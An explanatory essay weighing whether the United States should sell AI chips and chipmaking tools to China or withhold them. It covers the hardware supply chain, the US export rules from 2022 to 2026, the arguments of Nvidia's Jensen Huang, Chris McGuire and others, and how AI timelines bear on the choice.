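# Keeping a rival on one's own AI hardware or letting it build its own: which is safer

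## What it means for a country to run its AI on a rival's hardware

Training and running a modern AI system takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, processors that do many calculations in parallel. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the fastest of these chips, and Chinese companies want them. The United States can let China buy or rent the hardware (supply), or withhold it and usually the tools for making it (denial). Supply keeps China dependent but gives its AI developers more compute. Denial leaves them with less, at least for a time, and gives China a stronger reason to reach self-supply, the ability to design, make and program AI chips without foreign consent.

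The US government has tried both supply and denial since 2022, sometimes in the same month for different goods. China already wanted to make its own chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a 2014 national policy aimed to build a world-leading chip industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030. The dispute is over how much denial speeds up that plan, how much continued supply would slow it down, and which outcome leaves the world safer.

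### The layers of AI hardware

An AI chip begins as a design. The American companies Nvidia and AMD lead the field, and China's leading designer is Huawei, a telecommunications company whose AI chips are called Ascend. China depends less on foreign companies for design than for most other layers of the supply chain, although American firms sell much of the software used to lay out chips. The factory's capabilities also limit how good a chip can be.

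Nvidia has no chip factory of its own, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. China's leading foundry is SMIC. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC packs about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area and will keep that advantage through 2030. Packing transistors more densely lets a chip of the same size do more arithmetic.

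The logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, sits idle when memory does not supply data fast enough. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce HBM, but according to Epoch AI, Chinese HBM is two generations behind and memory currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else.

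Even a Chinese AI chip can be made mostly of foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Foundries and memory makers depend in turn on chipmaking tools. The hardest to copy is the lithography machine, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and it has never been allowed to ship them to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure slows production, raises the cost and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines before 2030. China depends more on foreign suppliers for chipmaking tools than for any other part of the AI hardware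 supply chain, and this dependence extends to everything SMIC and CXMT make.

Dependence on a rival's software differs from dependence on its chips because it doesn't rely on shipments across a border. Developers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. Leaving CUDA means paying to rewrite code and retrain engineers, but a company that has done this no longer depends on it.

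The last part is the data centre, where thousands of chips work as one machine. China builds its own data centres and needs nobody's permission. Its AI companies also rent capacity in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts that rented capacity at roughly a fifth of China's compute.

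"The rival's hardware" is a loose phrase, because much of what China needs comes from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Washington influences those suppliers partly through diplomacy and partly through the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims legal authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced factory uses some, so the rule applies widely. But it has limits, and Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* lists a bill before the Senate that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

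### How to count compute

AI chips differ so much in speed that a count of chips means little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent: a chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by that of the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. US regulators measure the same thing as total processing performance, or TPP. Put simply,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in the calculation.

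An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100-equivalent.

Comparisons in H100-equivalents are likely to overstate China's computing power because the unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die and therefore the same score, but one moves 4 terabytes a second to and from memory and the other 1.6. That difference matters a lot when a model is producing text, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's contents from memory. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's chips probably achieve less in use than their scores imply, since Huawei's CANN software leaves more of their capacity idle than CUDA does on Nvidia's chips.

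### Three kinds of access

A country shares its hardware network with a rival when it lets the rival do one or more of three things. The rival can buy chips and install them at home. It can rent them by remote access, sending its work over the internet to chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country. Or it can use foreign foundries and tools. For example, a Chinese company can design a chip and have TSMC make it, or SMIC can buy foreign machines and make the chip in China.

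Selling chips, renting them out and selling the machines that make them put the supplier in different positions. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working after Washington bans further sales, so a ban hurts the buyer only as its existing chips age. Access to a rented chip can end as soon as the provider loses permission to serve the customer. A chipmaking machine also keeps working, though it needs parts and servicing, and each one sold makes the buyer less dependent on the seller. People who favour selling China chips to keep it dependent therefore have no reason to favour selling it lithography machines, and many do not.

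US law has treated chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing separately. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued one rule for chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and another for the tools that make them, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Renting mostly fell outside both. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, BIS had long advised that a provider of computing capacity needs no licence for the service because it ships nothing to its customer. A Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. One limit, on which BIS now insists, was that the exporter already needed a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's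 compute.

### What the US rules have opened and closed

The table shows how each kind of access stood for China after each main change.

| From | Buying chips | Renting chips abroad | Foreign foundries and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Closed for the fastest chips | Largely open | Closed for advanced chipmaking tools |
| November 2023 | Closed for slowed-down versions too | Largely open | Closed for more tools |
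| 2025 | H20 closed in April, reopened from July | Largely open | Foundries must vet chip designers |
| January 2026 | H200 open to licence, case by case | Largely open | No change |
| November 2026 | No change | Licence needed above a low threshold | Vetting of designers tightened |

The first rules, dated 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off their high-end chips. The rules restricted a chip only if its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips were both above set limits, and Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* counts two errors in this design: too much weight on link speed,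 and an underestimate of how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

The US export rules of October 2023, which took effect on 17 November, dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). The main threshold was 4,800, less than a third of an H100's TPP. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory, which fell below the threshold. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence, but in July it said it would grant the licences.

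In January 2025, BIS's rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out the checks a foundry can use to show that an advanced chip it makes for a customer is not a restricted AI chip. In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme.

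On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 matches the H100 in processing performance and has more and faster memory. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the implementing rule on 13 January, and the rule took effect on publication two days later. Under it, BIS would judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP limit is more than four times what the 2023 rules allowed.

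The Federal Register (2026) sets out the terms of the permission. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no one barred by the rules can use the chips remotely. Beijing has turned away approved chips.

Ten months later the government restricted renting. The rule, announced in BIS (2026), took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives, or will give, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies with such ties to Macau or the other countries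 under a US arms embargo.

At 16,000 TPP each, about 750 H100s would reach 12 million TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's newer and faster chips. Both figures are far smaller than the clusters that train leading models. A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work across data centres, because the rule adds together those that share workloads. The licence requirement also continues to apply after the chips are delivered. An operator that installed them for a French bank needs permission to rent them later to a Chinese AI company, as the National Law Review (2026) explains.

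The same rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The rule also narrows the ways a foundry can clear an advanced chip for a Chinese designer, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

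Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that BIS guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and said requests would be reviewed case by case. How far the rule restricts access therefore depends on licensing decisions BIS has not yet made. ChinaTalk notes that the text lists no factors for those decisions. It also notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting in Virginia is unaffected for now. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has legal authority for the whole rule, because BIS itself supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access and Congress has not passed it.

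Since November, Washington has been willing to consider selling China H200s while it restricts the renting of similar chips abroad. An argument for this combination is that a sale can carry a volume cap and a fee, but a supplier can also switch off a rented chip and cannot recall a sold one. The rules look more like the work of different offices at different times than the result of a single view about dependence. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule.

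### Four meanings of "safer"

People who argue about these rules often mean different things by safety, and some of their disagreement disappears once they say which.

Many people who ask which policy is safer are thinking of the American lead in AI, measured by how many months Chinese developers take to match the best American models. ChinaTalk judges the remote-access rule by this measure and estimates that it would extend the lead by about six months if the Commerce Department enforces it. A lead improves safety if the leader uses the time to make its systems safer, or if the world is better off with that country ahead than with its rival ahead, but a longer lead doesn't guarantee either.

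The US government's stated reason for its export controls is military risk. BIS said the 2023 controls were needed to keep China from getting technologies it could use to modernise its armed forces. According to CSIS, selling only to civilians does not address this concern, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial AI available to the military. A missile guidance system or a drone swarm may run a model that is years behind the frontier on chips China can already make, and a longer American lead in AI would then do little to reduce the military risk.

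Safety can also mean a lower risk of war, especially over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. China has more to lose by attacking the island if it depends on those factories than if it is cut off from them, and it may see the cut-off itself as a hostile act. Each new control also strains relations. Global News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one chip customer to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and that China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion.

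Fourth, a country's reliance on a rival's hardware could make it easier to limit dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Governments that wanted to cap the training of very powerful systems would need to know who holds how much compute, and a supplier with sales records and inspection rights knows more about that than an outsider does. Both the H200 terms and the remote-access rule require companies to track who uses the chips. That knowledge covers only hardware that passes through the United States or its allies, so a rival with its own supply chain can build clusters that no foreign seller has a record of.

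A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. The sale of H200s to China is an example. In BIS (2026), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, says that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and therefore better frontier models. Both can be right, in which case the sales shorten the lead and add to military risk, but may still help with the other two by keeping China a customer.

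The remote-access rule has roughly the opposite effects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects it to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If he is right, the United States gains months of lead now but loses some of its leverage over China and some of its view into Chinese AI. *All In*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side even as China hurried to replace American technology. That bet looks best to someone who cares most about the next few years of AI progress. Someone more worried about Taiwan, or about an eventual agreement to limit AI, has reason to want China to remain a customer.

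## The case for keeping the rival as a customer

The best-known advocate of supplying the rival is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years and resigned in November 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). He made the case that April in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the United States should get the newest chips first and have the most of them, but Nvidia should still compete in China with less advanced ones. By his count, China has half of the world's AI developers and is the largest contributor of open models, which anyone can download and run. Those models now run on American hardware. If Nvidia has to stay out of China, Huang expects developers there to tune their models for Huawei's chips, which would give buyers in India or Africa who want a free Chinese model a reason to buy Chinese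 chips.

The Trump administration gave similar reasons in July 2025 for letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reports that he said the aim was to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, focused more on Huawei. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), he argued that H20 sales would make it harder for Huawei to win more of the global market. The Daily Wire later quoted him as saying that Huawei would welcome a ban on American chips in China, because it could take over the home market and use it to scale up for the rest of the world.

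Lutnick's "one step ahead" is a rule for selling China chips only slightly better than Huawei's best. Suppose Huawei's best chip scores 50 on some measure of speed and Nvidia's best scores 400. The United States would allow Nvidia to sell a chip that scores 60, which Chinese buyers would choose over Huawei's even though it is only a little faster. When Huawei reaches 60, the United States would allow 70. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this a "sliding scale" and contrasts it with the Biden administration's fixed limit, which Huawei would one day pass and then have the Chinese market to itself.

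### How selling chips could keep China dependent

The argument has four steps, and they are not equally strong.

A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia chips writes its code for CUDA and hires engineers who know it, so its next chips are easier to put to use if they also come from Nvidia. Just Security, a law and policy journal, accepts that this creates some path dependence and that each further dollar of AI investment then tends to strengthen the American industry rather than the Chinese one.

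Huawei meanwhile loses revenue that would have paid for its next chip. It also loses users, which may matter more, because a software platform improves as users find and report its faults. Huang told Patel that CUDA still has bugs, but years of use have removed enough of them for developers to trust it. Huawei's CANN can earn that trust only if many developers put up with it while it is worse, and few will if they can buy Nvidia's chips.

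Sales also pay for American research, though Nvidia can evidently fund its own without China. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that revenue from world markets funds the research and hiring behind the American lead. It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that American companies affected by export controls since 2010 lost 8.9% of their revenue on average. But that average covers many companies and kinds of goods, and Nvidia has fared very differently. Its revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, according to Observer, while it was selling China almost no AI chips. Bloomberg's analysts, quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025), put possible H200 sales in China at $10 billion a year, less than 3% of Nvidia's revenue at that quarterly rate. The same $10 billion would mean much more to Huawei's chip business,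 so the revenue argument is stronger when applied to Huawei's budget than to Nvidia's.

Finally, a country that sells chips to its rival can later cut off the supply. Lutnick implied this with the word "addicted", and the threat is stronger if the rival has let its own chip industry decline. But a buyer who expects a cut-off will prepare for it. The Internet Governance Project uses this point to argue against denying chips to a rival, saying that each time a government uses its position in a network as a weapon, the other side tries harder to leave the network. The objection applies equally to selling chips in order to make a future cut-off more painful.

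### What a lab has to rewrite to leave CUDA

Researchers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and much of that description carries over to another company's chips. The kernels that run the model are harder to carry over. Each operation in the model needs a kernel, a small program that divides the arithmetic among the parts of the chip and schedules memory access. Nvidia supplies ready-made kernels in libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices. Its NCCL library moves data between chips working on the same model. Labs also write their own kernels when they invent a new technique or want the last few per cent of speed.

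A CUDA kernel does not run unmodified on an Ascend chip. A lab that switches has to replace its calls to Nvidia's libraries with calls to Huawei's, rewrite its own kernels for a chip with a different internal layout, rework how it splits the model among machines with different memory and connections, and test everything again. When a training run fails, the engineers must find out whether the fault is in their code or in the platform. With CUDA, Huang says, it is more likely to be in their code. On a younger platform they can't assume that, and they may spend weeks looking in the wrong place.

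Besides the code it wrote, a lab that leaves Nvidia gives up the wide availability of Nvidia's hardware and the help of its engineers. Huang says several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, including some in every cloud, so CUDA code will run almost anywhere its author wants. Nvidia also sends engineers to help AI labs, and he says they often double the speed of a lab's software.

Patel doubted that any of this keeps the customers who matter most. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. OpenAI writes kernels in Triton, a language that can compile for several makers' hardware. Huang replied that such moves take a lot of work and that Anthropic is a special case. Each is probably right about some customers. A start-up or a university group has strong reasons to stay with CUDA, but a large lab has the resources to leave, and large labs train the most capable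 models. Switching may also be getting easier for everyone. Patel pointed out that AI systems are well suited to writing kernels, because a computer can immediately check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs, and Huang said Nvidia already uses AI heavily to write its own.

Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own. According to Rhodium Group, it is reportedly building software to translate CUDA-based models to run on its Ascend chips. It did something similar with phones. Its HarmonyOS system ran Android apps until enough developers had written native ones, and in 2024 Huawei launched a version without Android. The Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, adapted its V4 model for Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026. Analysts in the article say DeepSeek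 still relies on Nvidia chips for training. So far, lock-in has slowed the largest Chinese labs' move away from Nvidia but has not prevented it.

### Nvidia's 2025 warning about Huawei

In 2025, Nvidia gave the US government a document that quantified the threat from Huawei. The Wire China, which has reviewed it, reports that Nvidia warned Huawei's sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out of China, and that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave it "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". The document gave no date for this.

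Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. It forecast that by the end of 2026 SMIC would have made more than 700,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and would be making 50,000 a month. By 2027, it forecast, SMIC would also be making several million of the older 910B. Lutnick gave Congress a far lower figure in June 2025, saying China could make 200,000 advanced chips that year. Nvidia took the estimates in its document from think tanks, consultancies and banks, and did no new modelling.

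Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls who supports them, objects that a count of chips is poor evidence of whether anyone would choose them over Nvidia's. The document left out the difference in performance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who helped design the controls as an official, took a high estimate for 2025 of 800,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs and calculated that together they would have 5.3% of the processing power of the chips Nvidia made that year. He expects the gap to widen even if Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027.

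The stockpile is even weaker evidence. The document cited a Reuters report that Huawei held 2 to 3 million AI chips, but TSMC made them, and Huawei got them through a Chinese intermediary in breach of US rules. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on AI chips, asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many in China.

Nvidia declined to discuss the document with The Wire China. Its spokesperson said that leading Chinese models already run well on Chinese hardware, and that this proves China can produce competitive AI systems. When Patel told Huang that a 910C has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that Chinese companies "use twice as many". He said that power is cheap in China, so they can afford to run a larger number of less efficient chips, and that Huawei, as a networking company, knows how to connect them.

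That reply is fair for a single Chinese data centre, but it doesn't support the claim about world demand. A company that needs two or three chips to match one of Nvidia's has to make two or three times as many, and McGuire's figure already allows for that difference. The document would have been more convincing as a warning about the 2030s. Heim thinks there are good arguments against export controls, but that Nvidia made poor ones.

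### The seller's interest

Nvidia has a lot to gain from supplying China. In May 2025 Huang said that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had just announced a $5.5 billion charge because of the licence requirement on the H20.

Which controls Nvidia objects to also depends on its own interest. The argument that a ban only speeds up Chinese competitors applies to chipmaking machines as well as to chips, and Rhodium Group notes that toolmakers such as ASML have long made it. But Nvidia competes with Huawei, so it gains if SMIC can't buy good machines, and Rhodium Group expects Nvidia to want the controls on them to stay. McGuire thinks these controls account for much of Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Selling chips "one step ahead" therefore goes together with withholding the machines.

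Some of the case, including the point that switching costs are real, does not depend on trusting Nvidia, which profits from the sales. The Internet Governance Project acknowledges that Huang's views suit Nvidia but agrees with him that losing world markets would hurt the United States more than Chinese AI would. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, favours letting China buy advanced chips from Taiwan because China would then depend on the island as much as America does. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee set up to counter China's Communist Party, has endorsed selling chips slightly better than China's own to prolong its dependence, though only under a tight cap on China's total compute.

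### What has to be true for supply to be safer

Supplying China with American AI hardware is the safer policy only if it slows China's progress towards making its own, and if the extra compute does less harm than China's independence from American hardware would.

Whether sales slow Huawei depends on displacement, the share of imported compute that replaces Chinese compute instead of adding to it. Suppose Chinese companies import a million H100-equivalents. If 800,000 of them replace Huawei chips, Huawei loses those sales and China's total rises by only 200,000. If Huawei would still have sold every chip it could make, it loses no sales and China gains the whole million. China looked closer to the second case in mid-2026, when Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Los Angeles Times that demand for AI chips there still exceeded supply. Huawei might still lose something,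 because developers with Nvidia chips would keep writing for CUDA and be harder to win over once Huawei's output grew.

The policy also depends on Beijing letting the chips in. Chinese officials knew its purpose because Lutnick had announced it on television. OODA Loop, citing the Financial Times, reports that some senior leaders found his remark insulting and that China then pushed harder to replace foreign chips. By December 2025, Sacks was saying that China had worked out the strategy and was rejecting the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Rhodium Group sees a flaw in the sliding scale itself, because if Washington allows better chips whenever Huawei improves, China can get better American chips by helping Huawei. It thinks keeping China dependent was arguably workable before October 2022, but that three years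 of controls have taught Chinese companies to hedge against whatever Washington offers. Huang told Patel in April 2026 that it was not too late. A month later he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang told the Associated Press in June 2026 that officials should be "very specific about the risk" before they restrict exports (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Patel had described a specific risk to him two months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and the company had held the model back so that others could repair them. Patel argued that a Chinese lab with more compute might have built such a model first and could have run many more copies of it. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on an ordinary amount of fairly ordinary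 hardware, which China already has in abundance. He said he would rather have American and Chinese researchers agree on what nobody should use AI for.

But he also said that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, and that "of course we're going to send them compute". If the chips are better, Chinese labs can do more with them, even if they already have enough compute for one model like Mythos. The Internet Governance Project doubts that this matters much. It doesn't think AI has a finish line after which the winner holds decisive power, and it doesn't expect a lead of six or nine months in chips to settle a war. Someone who agrees can accept the added compute as a small drawback of keeping China as a customer. For someone who thinks a few months could decide who finds the next set of software flaws first, the drawback is large and immediate, while the benefit comes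 years later and only if China would not have become independent anyway.

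## The case for withholding the hardware

People who favour denial see a shortage of chips as the main thing holding back China's AI, and they want to prolong the shortage. A week after Trump announced the H200 sales to China, Chris McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that America has a commanding lead in AI hardware and "no strategic rationale for giving it away". In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

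The argument runs as follows:

1. Compute limits how capable a country's AI can become and how many people can use it.
2. China cannot make enough AI chips for its own needs, and will not be able to for years.
3. Beijing will try to make its own chips whatever Washington sells it.
4. So each chip sold adds to China's compute and does little to slow Chinese chipmaking.

### What each author relies on

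McGuire's main arguments concern compute and the shortage. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the only American advantage. The compute needed to train a leading model has also grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Huawei can't keep up with that growth. By McGuire's generous estimate, its total compute falls relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also told a Senate committee that compute was likely the "decisive factor" (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

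The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has estimated how many months of lead American labs should get from having more compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the method. IFP estimates that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is closer to seven months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

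Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. This supports the claim that compute matters, but it also suggests that denying it has a limited effect, since halving China's compute would set its labs back by about three months. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives a reason to expect a larger effect than past trends imply, because labs with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and, increasingly, use their own models to do the research.

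Compute also determines how many customers a country can serve. McGuire found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owns and runs, and he thinks this is because Chinese companies have too few chips at home. If they could buy American chips to use at home, they could use Huawei's in data centres abroad. Huang fears that withholding American chips from China will spread Chinese chips to India and Africa, but McGuire expects that selling American chips to China would do so sooner.

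The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, focuses on Beijing's intentions. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) count more than $150 billion of Chinese spending on chip independence since 2014. They think it fanciful that selling China American chips would make Xi Jinping give up that goal, and they expect Chinese companies to drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei is good enough. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to provoke it. His examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off first, but a cutoff could still affect how quickly it does so.

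If China's chip shortage is real and Beijing's plans to make its own chips are fixed, American chips would displace almost no Chinese ones. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Smith and Burack point out that Nvidia cannot meet demand, so those chips would also come from production that American companies want.

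Anthropic has a commercial interest in withholding the hardware, as Nvidia has in selling it. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and it buys many chips. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic, since McGuire and Heritage reach the same conclusion and don't sell AI models.

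### Why withhold the tools and memory as well

Since a chipmaking machine brings self-supply closer and a finished chip does not, the choices about the two combine into four policies.

| | Sell chipmaking tools | Withhold chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell chips** | More compute now, faster self-supply | More compute now, slower self-supply |
| **Withhold chips** | Less compute now, faster self-supply | Less compute now, slower self-supply |

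Supporters of denial want to avoid the bottom left of the table, where China would have both the strongest reason to build its own industry and the machines to do it. Feith thinks current policy is too close to this. He told the senators that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American ones that ship from plants abroad. He thinks this equipment may be the most important export-control issue, and supports the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied rules into line with American ones.

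Huawei's history shows why tools matter. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world and had TSMC make it. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, he says, the company made no AI chips until 2024, and the next one was substantially worse. Huawei could still design chips but had lost access to the factory that made them. McGuire accepts that China is very good at building industries it used to lack, but he thinks chipmaking is the hardest because it requires the most complicated machines ever made and China can't buy them.

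A shortage of memory also limits Huawei's chip output. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million logic dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of high-bandwidth memory. If China could import that memory freely, it could turn many more of those dies into working chips without better machines. Any H200 sold to China would carry a type of memory that American companies may not sell there separately.

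Some people who oppose broad chip bans still want to withhold chipmaking equipment. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, calls allied controls on equipment far more effective than blanket restrictions on chips. This position is in the top right of the table, and it also suits Nvidia's interests. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) is in the bottom right. It proposes that democracies share both chips and equipment among themselves and deny both to adversaries. The two camps agree on withholding equipment and argue mostly about finished chips. The main reason to withhold chips too is that equipment controls don't limit the compute China could import this year.

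### When a temporary lead is worth having

Smith and Burack say the controls were meant to prolong an American advantage "during a critical period of AI development", not to work perfectly forever. Whether that temporary advantage justifies the controls depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to settle military or economic contests and when China can make enough chips for itself.

Suppose China would become self-sufficient in chips in 2037 if it could keep buying American ones, but in 2033 if it couldn't. Both dates are invented for the example.

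- If decisive AI arrives in 2028, denial works. China is short of chips when it matters, and its stronger chip industry comes too late to change the result.
- If it arrives in 2035, denial has backfired. China already makes its own chips, whereas under supply it would still need American ones.
- If it arrives in 2050, China has its own chips under either policy. What remains of the choice is how strong its chip companies have become and how much hostility the controls have caused.

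The bargain therefore looks worst when decisive AI arrives in the years between the two self-supply dates. The length of that period depends on how much denial speeds China up. McGuire, Feith, and Smith and Burack think denial hardly speeds it up at all, because Beijing is already trying as hard as it can. If they are right, the period disappears, and denial is better for the American lead whenever AI arrives. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues more narrowly that strict controls would add little to Beijing's efforts "at this point", since China now knows that Washington could cut it off at any time. This claim is easier to accept, because even someone who thought the 2022 controls were a mistake could agree with it.

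The 2026 forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon come largely from Anthropic. Amodei wrote in June that if AI keeps improving with compute for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a May paper, Anthropic said it expects transformative AI by 2028 and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts now. Amodei thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

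Forecasts for Chinese chips give later dates. At a CFR briefing, McGuire said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for two years, and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese lithography machines before 2030. On these dates, decisive AI would arrive well before China could supply its own chips, which favours withholding the hardware. AI arriving that early would also make each exported chip more dangerous than it looks on the day of sale. City Journal points out that the chips that run chatbots today will soon run far more autonomous systems, and a seller can't take them back.

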